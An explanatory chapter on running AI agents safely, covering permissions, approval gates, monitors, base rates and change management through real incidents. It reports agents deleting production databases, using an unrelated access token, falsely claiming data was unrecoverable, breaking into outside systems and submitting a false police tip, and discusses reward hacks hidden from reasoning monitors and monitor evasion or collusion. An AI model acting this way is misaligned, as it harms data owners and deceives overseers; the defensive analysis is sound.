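In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Replit's users build apps by describing them to an AI, and SaaStr had been building one with the agent for nine days. SaaStr gives its account in *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*. It had declared a freeze on changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then falsely told SaaStr that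 recovery was impossible. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data manually.

Replit used the same database for development, where the agent was supposed to work, and production, which held live data. SaaStr had not realised this. Without a permission control separating the two, an agent that could freely change test data could also delete real records. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's design made it impossible to enforce a freeze.

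Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" in a 20 July post reproduced by NDTV, and promised a refund and an investigation. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported days later that separate databases were already in beta. According to Replit's current documentation page *Development and production*, each published app now gets its own production database. The company also improved its restore function and announced a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr thought the separate databases would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

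A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, according to its founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Nine seconds later, the production database and the backups in the same volume were gone. The agent's rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested.

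Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could delete data. He writes that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the company hadn't made the choice obvious. Both accounts are partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, not to one kind of operation, as Crane wanted. Still, a token limited to the test environment should have protected the live data.

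Railway later recovered the data and changed its programming interface so that customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion before it takes effect. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the incident prompted the change. Railway's website had already offered this delay, but the agent had used the programming interface.

Each company has therefore closed the gap that had hurt a customer. The change seems less widespread among users. Nine months after the Replit incident, another agent still had permission to take a destructive action, with only written instructions against doing so. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

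### How much protection does human approval give?

Both deletions might suggest that a person should approve everything an agent does. For a long time, Claude Code came close to this by asking the user before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and by August the figure was 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because if 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer accepts 99% of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share of such commands that testers caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known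 as approval fatigue.

Anthropic now offers "auto mode", in which an AI classifier replaces many of the prompts, and in August it made this the default on several plans. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick first check stops anything suspicious, and a slower second check decides whether the suspicion was justified. When given the same commands as the testers, the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89%.

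Combining the testers' reviews with the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

The 89% doesn't carry over to every kind of mistake. In its March tests, Anthropic measured these error rates for the two checks together:

| Test set | Error | Rate |
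|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Dangerous action allowed | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action allowed | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated a vague remark as permission. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a far higher miss rate of 81% in a separate test of 128 ambiguous tasks. Anthropic has since improved the classifier, and its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7% in tests with Apollo Research.

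The testers also had less at stake than a user protecting their own data, so careful reviewers may catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running longer, but it advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The case for fewer approvals is that people have limited attention. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 400 refunds a day. Checking each for two minutes would take an employee more than 13 hours, so in practice the employee would glance at them and might catch 14% of the bad ones, as the testers did. If only the 40 riskiest refunds needed approval, careful checks would take 80 minutes and might catch 60% of the bad ones in that group. This would stop more bad refunds overall as long as the group included at least a quarter of all the bad ones. Claude Code's users also seem to engage more with larger decisions,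 since they reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, though some of those rejections probably concern style or design rather than safety.

The gate's weakness is that someone has to know in advance which actions are dangerous. If it applies to refunds above 150 euros, fraudsters will soon ask for 149. A series of actions can also be harmful even if no single one looks risky. The shop can reduce fraud below the threshold by sending a few randomly chosen small refunds to the same employee. To guard against harmful sequences, it needs limits on combinations of actions and a monitor that reads the whole conversation.

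On balance, the shop should require approval for fewer actions, provided that software blocks any action the agent never needs to take. System designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, as CyberScoop notes in its report on the six agencies' guidance.

The employee also has to understand what they are approving. The request that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so even an attentive reviewer might have taken it for test data. A useful approval prompt would have shown that the volume held the live database and its backups, and Railway was better placed than Cursor to supply that information. For a refund, the prompt should show the amount, the account and any earlier refunds from the shop's records, because the agent's summary could repeat a fraudster's false claims.

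A delay can sometimes replace an approval. Railway, for example, now holds deletions for two days. The shop could similarly hold refunds above 100 euros for a day before paying them, and cancel any that turn out to be wrong. This works only if a person or a system checks the refunds during that day.

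## How are agents monitored at work, and how much do monitors catch?

Even if the shop holds a refund for a day before paying it, a person or a program still has to notice that the refund is wrong. The usual software checks on uptime, errors and speed won't do this. When the refund agent pays a fraudster, the payment system accepts the request and returns a success code within half a second, so these checks find no fault.

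Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of deployed AI systems into six categories. The last column applies them to the refund agent.

| Category | Question | What the shop could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Refund decisions that employees later reverse |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Uptime, failed tool calls, response times |
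| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | Customers who misunderstand a refusal or ask for a person |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Messages and order fields that contain injected instructions |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Refusals that deny customers a legal right |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers get more wrongful refusals |

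Operational monitoring tracks uptime, errors and speed. Workshop participants and researchers discussed it less than most other categories, perhaps because existing tools already handle much of it.

Rao and colleagues drafted the categories from 23 papers, then held their three workshops in April and May 2025. They expanded the set to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions, and sorted workshop comments and excerpts from the papers by theme. The result is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how common each difficulty is or how well any monitor works.

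Monitoring methods and tools lack trusted standards. Participants asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial tools, and some didn't know what they should do after a tool found an anomaly.

A wrong decision by an AI system doesn't produce an error code, so someone has to work out what the right decision was. In live use, that information often comes late, costs a lot or never comes. The shop may not learn that it paid a fraudster until the same person tries again. Without right answers, a team also struggles to set a baseline, to decide how large a deviation should trigger a review, and to detect drift, a gradual change in the inputs or in the system's performance.

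The information that exists is scattered. Logs sit in separate systems, developers often don't know how deployers use their models, and each public database of AI incidents has its own criteria. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts, which their employer can't see. Companies also have little incentive to publish their incidents. Human reviewers can't keep up with a system that grows quickly, and Rao and colleagues list how to divide the work between human and automated reviewers as an open question.

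### Four ways to watch an agent

Fixed rules are the simplest kind of monitor. A rule might raise an alert when the refunds on an order exceed what the customer paid, or when the agent opens a dummy customer record that no real task requires. Rules are exact and cost little to run, and an employee can see at once why an alert appeared. But they detect only problems that somebody anticipated.

Pattern detection compares current activity with a baseline. In the invented permission review, the refund agent made 6,300 refunds in 90 days, or 70 a day. If refunds arrive independently, the daily count typically varies by about √70, or 8.4. The shop could set an alert at three times that distance above the average, so that 96 or more refunds in a day would trigger it. A bad batch of kettles would trigger the alert even though the agent had done nothing wrong. A fraudster who took five extra refunds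 a day probably would not, and if the shop recalculated the baseline every month, the baseline would soon include those refunds.

Ordinary software monitoring already relies on rules and patterns, while AI monitors are newer. An AI monitor reads a trace with written instructions on what to look for, then returns a score and usually a reason. It can detect, for example, that an agent treated a forwarded email as a manager's approval, which a count of refunds would not show. But it can also misread the trace, and an instruction hidden in a customer's message might influence the monitor as well as the agent.

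In human sampling, employees read randomly chosen traces, whether or not they triggered an alert. This is the best way to find problems that nobody has written a rule or an instruction for, provided they aren't rare. An employee who reads 200 random traces has an 87% chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% of traces, but a 2% chance of seeing one that affects one in 10,000.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

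A monitor can check an agent's action before it happens or review it afterwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes a blocking monitor that looks for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

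Blocking can prevent irreversible harm, such as an email that reveals a customer's address. But the monitor has to decide quickly, using only what has happened so far, and its false alarms interrupt legitimate work. If a blocking monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless tool calls and its errors are independent, an agent that makes 40 harmless calls has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. If the monitor wrongly stops 0.1%, the chance is 4%.

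A review after an agent has acted can take longer, use a more expensive model and compare several runs. It could find that a shop's agent made two 150-euro refunds for one order on different days, even if each looked fine at the time. The shop would have paid both by then, so it should block the few actions it can't reverse and leave most of the others to later review.

### One alert, from detection to correction

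Suppose the shop runs a nightly program that compares the photographs attached to customers' claims. On Tuesday night, it finds the same picture of a broken coffee machine in claims from two accounts and raises an alert with links to both traces.

An employee opens the traces on Wednesday morning and checks the payment system, which shows that the agent paid 180 euros on each claim. She then requires approval for every refund that depends on a photograph. The shop stops the loss within half an hour of her reading the alert, and the agent can keep answering other customers.

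She then searches three months of claims to see how far the problem extends, and finds the same photograph in four more, which brings the loss to 1,080 euros. The agent has access to only one conversation at a time, so it couldn't detect that other customers had sent the same photograph, and the harness didn't compare photographs across conversations.

An engineer adds that comparison to the harness, so a match goes to an employee before any money is sent. The tests include exact copies, resized copies and an honest customer who sends the same photograph twice because the first upload seemed to fail. Once the check passes these tests, the shop removes the temporary approval gate.

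The employee also notices that the earliest of the six payments was seven weeks old. The nightly program had compared only the past week's photographs, so the shop extends the comparison to three months and replays the old claims to confirm that the program would now raise the alert sooner. A software team would handle a fault in a web form in much the same way. The main difference is that here the agent had followed its instructions and every program had worked as its engineers intended.

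### Why most alerts can be false

That alert was real, but most alerts may be false, even from a monitor that sounds accurate. Suppose an organisation's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

- Harmful actions flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Harmless actions flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Total alerts: 10,089

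Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts point to harmful actions, or about one in 112. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 841 hours, and the monitor would still have missed ten harmful actions.

Most alerts are false because the base rate, the share of actions that are harmful, is low. There are almost 10,000 harmless actions for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alerts than there are harmful actions. Catching more of the harmful actions hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught all 100, about 99% of its alerts would still be false. For half of its alerts to be real, it would have to flag only about one in 11,000 harmless actions.

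Real base rates can be this low or lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports rates from the company's automated review of past transcripts. The review found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses (100 in a million) and unauthorised transfers of data in fewer than 0.0002% (two in a million). At the second rate, the monitor in the example would raise about 5,600 alerts for each real one. The true rates could be higher, since Anthropic could count only what its review detected.

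Base rates vary enormously between settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking exercise run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5, running without the safeguards Anthropic applies to generally released models, took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If a monitor had the same error rates for whole runs as in the example, about 96% of its alerts in that exercise would be real. A vendor's claim that "96% of our alerts are real" therefore means little unless the buyer knows how common harmful actions were in the test.

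The ten harmful actions that the monitor missed are harder to find, because they are among 989,911 actions with no alert. An employee who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one. To estimate how much a monitor misses, the organisation has to plant harmful actions. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted cases, its true detection rate is probably between 82% and 95%, though this range applies only to problems that resemble the planted ones.

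### Staged review

An organisation can reduce the number of alerts people read by adding a slower, more careful monitor. Suppose this monitor reads all 10,089 alerts, keeps 90% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones, and discards the rest. People would then read 281 alerts, of which 81 are real.

This setup misses nine more harmful actions. The organisation can avoid most of these misses by making the initial monitor sensitive enough to catch 99% of harmful actions, though it then wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. As a result, the careful monitor has to process five times as much, and people get more alerts.

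| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught | False alerts people read | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 841 hours |
| Two stages | 81 | 200 | 23 hours |
| Two stages, with a more sensitive start | 89 | 1,000 | 91 hours |

The third arrangement catches almost as much as the single monitor with about a ninth of the human work. Real systems will probably do somewhat worse than the figures in the table. The harmless actions that reach the careful monitor already looked suspicious to the initial one, so the careful monitor may wrongly keep more than 2% of them. The monitors may also miss the same harmful actions, but that would matter less here because the careful monitor never sees what the initial one missed.

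### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and written reasoning, and it covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Because this review happened after the agent had acted, even a perfect monitor could not have prevented all damage.

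The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that in the first five months, the system monitored tens of millions of runs, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goal.

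Some agents tried to get around restrictions, upload files to the public internet, or manipulate their users with injected instructions. In one case, an automated program asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent eventually replied with commands to delete access keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. It concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions to finish a task, and found no evidence of motives beyond the task.

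If "tens of millions" means 20 million, OpenAI's monitor raised a moderate alert in about one run in 20,000, or roughly seven a day. People can read seven alerts a day carefully. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of runs would have produced 200,000 false alerts in the same period. OpenAI's monitor could have raised so few alerts because it is very precise, or because its threshold is high and it lets many lesser problems through. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many planted cases it missed.

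The missing 0.1% of traffic came mainly from custom and local setups, so it wasn't a random sample of ordinary work. Agents in these setups may well have unusual permissions.

OpenAI's main evidence of the monitor's quality was that it had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as others they hadn't reported. A critic objected that this is a weak test, and asked how OpenAI had tested the monitor against behaviour designed to escape detection. The critic is right that the test is weak, because employees tend to report what is easy to notice. If there were 100 bad runs and employees reported only the five most blatant, a monitor that caught those five and 45 others would fit OpenAI's description and still miss half.

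A member of OpenAI's monitoring team replied that a model would first have to think of such an evasion, and that OpenAI's current models seem to reveal their plans in their reasoning and have little control over what they write there. The monitor should therefore detect a model considering an evasion before the evasion succeeds. The researcher added that deliberate attempts to defeat the monitor, including training models to obscure their reasoning, were now a high priority.

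Another critic asked why a scheming model would report a copy of itself. The researcher agreed that collusion was a concern and said OpenAI checks each run several times with different monitors, including older models. The researcher still considered the strongest models the best monitors for now, because the usual problem is an agent overly focused on completing its task.

These are reasonable arguments for OpenAI's models as they were in March, but they may not hold for other developers' models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points to a benchmark that measures how well models can control their written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more control on it than any current model, and Gemini models in general showed more than OpenAI's. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

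### How a penalty can make reasoning less informative

A developer can also accidentally make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. Training scores a model's attempts at tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some attempts are "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might change a test so that faulty code passes.

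Suppose the scoring program can read the model's reasoning and deducts points when the reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. The second option may earn a higher score because the shortcut still earns points.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives evidence that this happens. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any model it released, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the written reasoning. In the passage that Cheng quotes, wording related to hacking fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

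A team that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large apparent improvement while the behaviour was probably getting worse. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its reward hacks would have missed at least 112 of every 1,000 at the start and at least 364 at the end.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring program no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. But this was one small experiment, and the percentages could be quite different for a large model.

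The shop can't inspect how its supplier trained the refund agent's model, but it can ask whether the supplier penalised the model's written reasoning during training. If the supplier did, or won't answer, the shop has more reason to base its monitoring on tool calls and payment records.

### Anthropic's searches of its old records

An organisation that keeps its traces can search them again when it learns of a new problem. Anthropic did this several times between July and October 2026, starting soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The searches show how much a review can miss when it starts with the wrong set of records.

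Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and announced on 30 July that several models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

The July review found three incidents but missed a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to publish quickly and used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. The agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The runs included a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

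Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four again is mildly reassuring. If each incident had an independent chance of being found, a search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. But the incidents weren't very independent, since they all came from tests built by the same partner, in which the model was wrongly told it was in a simulation. Anthropic also found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. The search therefore provides little information about how well the method would find a different kind of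 incident, or one that an agent had tried to hide.

In October, a case showed how long an action can go unnoticed even when nobody conceals it. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's form, saying it might have information about a killing.

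*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, says Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police hadn't known about it. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

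Ordinary monitoring would have had nothing to flag, since the page loaded and the form went through. A simple fixed rule that blocked the model from submitting forms outside a list of approved sites could have stopped the submission, if someone had foreseen the danger of letting a model invent tasks on live websites.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups cases like this into four categories: Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It described the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe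 than the four break-ins. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK's AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. A model without a connection can't submit a false tip, so for these tests removing access gives much stronger protection than a better monitor would. It also makes the tests less like real use, in which agents often need the web.

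The cut applies to evaluations, but the October report also covers Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, where the company still has to rely largely on monitoring. METR judged in October that this monitoring was weaker than the public evidence had suggested.

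## What counts as a change to an agent, and who approves it?

Each change the shop made after the invented photograph fraud could have caused a new fault. For example, if the harness's new photograph check had treated all pictures of cracked kettles as the same picture, it would have sent hundreds of honest claims to one employee. Change management is meant to catch such faults before they do much damage.

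### One change, from request to review

Suppose customers complain that the refund agent asks for a photo of the damage even when the item is a 9-euro mug. The head of customer service wants to reword one sentence of the agent's instructions so that the agent asks for a photo only when the customer's description is unclear.

She first writes a request containing the new sentence, her reason for it and the version of the instructions it would replace. A colleague then assesses the risk by asking what could go wrong, what it would cost and how quickly the shop could reverse it. Here, fraudsters could learn to describe damage clearly and stop sending pictures, which would leave the shop with no photographs to compare. The colleague suggests that the agent keep asking for a photograph above 50 euros.

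Someone other than the author approves the revised request. Engineers release the new sentence to a small share of customers, check that the agent behaves as described in the request, and then extend it to everyone. If the results are bad, they roll back to the previous version. A month later, the shop checks whether complaints fell and whether refunds without photographs rose more than expected.

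Whoever writes a change shouldn't be its only approver, because they know what they meant it to do and will tend to read it that way. A dishonest author could also weaken a control and then profit from it. *Streamlining change approval*, from Google's DORA research programme on software delivery, says this rule aims to ensure that no single person controls the process from end to end.

Many organisations distinguish standard, normal and emergency changes. A standard change is a low-risk, routine change that managers have approved in advance, such as replacing an access key every month. A normal change goes through all the steps above. In an emergency, staff make the change at once and complete the assessment afterwards, as the shop's employee did when she put refunds behind an approval gate. The shop can reasonably let one employee reduce the agent's powers, as long as extending them always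 takes two people. DORA advises making the normal process fast enough for emergencies too. This would avoid a separate process with fewer checks when people are most likely to make mistakes.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a technician failed to update one of eight servers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

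Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was filled. The new code in 2012 was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes/no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on.

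Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. Nobody noticed that one server still had the old code, and no written procedure required a second technician to check. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders without limit. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares.

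Knight's staff then tried to roll back the change by uninstalling the new code from the seven healthy servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started running on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented all this. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails went out about an error involving Power Peg, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

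Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly 7.5 million dollars when a trading desk continued to use test data after an exercise. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send wrong orders, and the SEC criticised this response as too narrow. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the charges.

### What can change an agent's behaviour

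A colleague could have found Knight's fault by comparing the code on the eight servers. But an agent can start behaving differently even when nobody has changed its code. The table assumes the shop also lets the refund agent search the shop's help pages and keep notes about customers.

| What changes | Example | Would ordinary code review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | An engineer rewrites the check on the refund limit | Yes |
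| Model version | The shop moves to a newer model | It shows the new name but not the effect |
| Instructions | The sentence about photographs | Only if the shop stores them with its code, and then it shows the words but not the effect |
| Tools | The payment company changes the data its refund service returns | Not if another company runs the service |
| Permissions | An administrator lets the agent's account issue vouchers | Usually not, because this happens on a settings page |
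| Memory | The agent notes that a customer "always gets refunds without photos" | No |
| Retrieved documents | Someone edits the help page on guarantees | No |
| Supplier's hidden updates | The supplier alters the model or its filters and keeps the name | No |

A reviewer needs test results as well as the text when someone rewords a sentence given to a model, because nobody can work out from reading the new sentence what the model will do with it. By contrast, a programmer who reads a new limit of 300 in the code of a web form knows what the form will do. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that a bank's change process assumes a model stays the same until the bank changes it, but a supplier's update can make last month's validation out of date even if the bank does nothing.

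OpenAI made such an update in April 2025, when it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, under the same name. Users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI later said that its automated evaluations and a small trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. If a refund agent's model changed like this, the agent might accept weak claims more readily, and the shop would find nothing in its own list of changes to explain the rise in refunds.

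Specifying a fixed model version, as an auditor would ask, gives good but incomplete protection. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so the shop may have to change models on the supplier's schedule. A version name also doesn't prove what is actually running. The shop can therefore send the agent the same 50 test claims every night and compare the results over time. A drastic change would show up the next morning, but detecting a drop in success from 95% to 90% would take roughly 430 runs, or nearly nine nights.

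### A registry of approved instructions

Before every run, the shop can check that the agent's instructions match the approved text. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a registry that stores each approved version with its hash. When a run starts, software hashes the instructions the agent is about to receive and compares the result with the registered hash. If they differ, the software raises an alert and suspends the agent until someone reviews the change.

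This check would catch an engineer who edits the live instructions to fix an urgent problem and forgets to tell anyone. If it runs on every server, it would also catch an installation that missed one of eight. The engineer who can edit the instructions must not also be able to edit the registry. If the harness inserts the customer's name or the date into the text, the shop has to hash the template before the harness fills it in, or every run will fail the check.

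In their recommended settings, only the riskiest agents are checked at every run, while others are checked daily or weekly. A weekly check seems too rare for an agent that pays out money, because an unapproved instruction could stay in use for days and computing a hash takes a tiny fraction of a second.

A matching hash shows that the text is the approved one, not that it is good or that the model behind it is the same. For models, Narayanan and Nagaraj want software to check the running version with the supplier, hourly for the riskiest agents, and to suspend an agent whose model has changed until it passes validation again. This check can only detect changes that the supplier reports. Suspension also leaves the shop without an agent, so it is better to test the new version while the old one is still working, if the supplier gives enough notice. Narayanan and Nagaraj have tested parts of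 their framework in a simulation with synthetic data, but not the registry.

### Release tests and gradual rollout

An automated release gate tests every new version to determine whether it can move to the next stage. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes one for a company's internal multi-agent marketing assistant. The gate measures five things, including the share of tasks completed (at least 80%), the share of safety tests passed (at least 95%) and the share of researched answers that cite evidence (at least 80%). It promotes a version that meets every target and rejects one with any score below 70% of its target. An engineer decides on any version in between.

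Over four weeks, the gate ran 38 times on more than 20 internal releases and rejected two versions. It would have promoted both without the measure for evidence. A gate can therefore miss a serious fault in something it doesn't measure, as OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy.

The shop shouldn't copy these targets. The assistant completed about 92–95% of tasks before the study, so a version could get more than ten percentage points worse and still pass. A version that failed 30% of its safety tests would be held rather than rejected, because the rejection threshold is 66.5%. The refund agent needs stricter targets for payments and personal data, and the gate should also compare each version with the previous one.

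Once a version passes, gradual rollout limits the harm from anything the tests missed. Suppose the shop gives the new version 10% of its 70 refunds a day. If the new version pays every claim, staff will probably notice within days, after a few dozen refunds at most. But at seven refunds a day, collecting 430 cases would take about two months, so a small shop has to use tests to find subtle regressions before release. The shop should also assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version. Otherwise a fraudster could open new chats until one reached the version that approves more refunds.

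### What a rollback can't undo

Rolling back an agent restores its earlier software and instructions but does not undo the actions it has already taken. A customer who has spent a mistaken refund may not return it, and one who was promised something by email may insist on receiving it. If the faulty version also sent requests to the warehouse agent, parcels may already be on their way.

The agent's memory has to be handled separately because the restored version will read notes that the faulty version wrote. If the shop records which release wrote each note, it can find and delete the suspect ones.

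The shop could make Knight's mistake too. Suppose the refund agent used to pay refunds on orders marked "priority" without asking for a photograph, and a new release reuses the mark for guarantee claims that an employee must examine. If the shop goes back to the old release and leaves the marks in place, the agent will pay those guarantee claims without asking for a photograph. The shop should rehearse the rollback with current data before the release. If it can't roll back safely, it can switch the agent off and send customers to employees.

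### When a change cancels an audit's conclusion

The shop would need a new audit every week if every small edit invalidated the last audit's conclusion, but ignoring all of them would soon leave the conclusion out of date. The auditor and the shop can agree in advance on which edits invalidate it, as in this invented table for the refund agent.

| Change | Who approves, besides the author | Tests before release | Effect on the audit's conclusion |
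|---|---|---|---|
| New layout for the agent's emails | A colleague | Automated tests | None |
| Reworded instruction | The employee responsible for the agent | Old and new versions compared, with hostile cases | Partial retest of the behaviour concerned |
| Limit raised from 200 to 300 euros | The finance manager | Limit tests on the harness, fraud cases | Partial retest of payments |
| Edited help page on guarantees | The owner of the returns policy | Guarantee cases | Partial retest of guarantee claims |
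| New model version | The employee responsible for the agent | All tests | Lapses |
| New tool or wider data access | The same employee and a security specialist | All tests and a permission review | Lapses |
| Unannounced supplier update | The same employee decides whether the agent keeps running | All tests, as soon as staff detect it | Suspended until the results are in |
| Emergency approval gate on all refunds | The employee on duty acts alone, and a colleague reviews it the next day | Quick check that the gate works | None, because the agent can do less |

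A new model means checking everything again, because it could alter any of the agent's decisions, including ones that seem unrelated to the change. A higher refund limit has a narrower effect. It makes each successful fraud more profitable and may attract more attempts, but it doesn't make the agent worse at protecting addresses.

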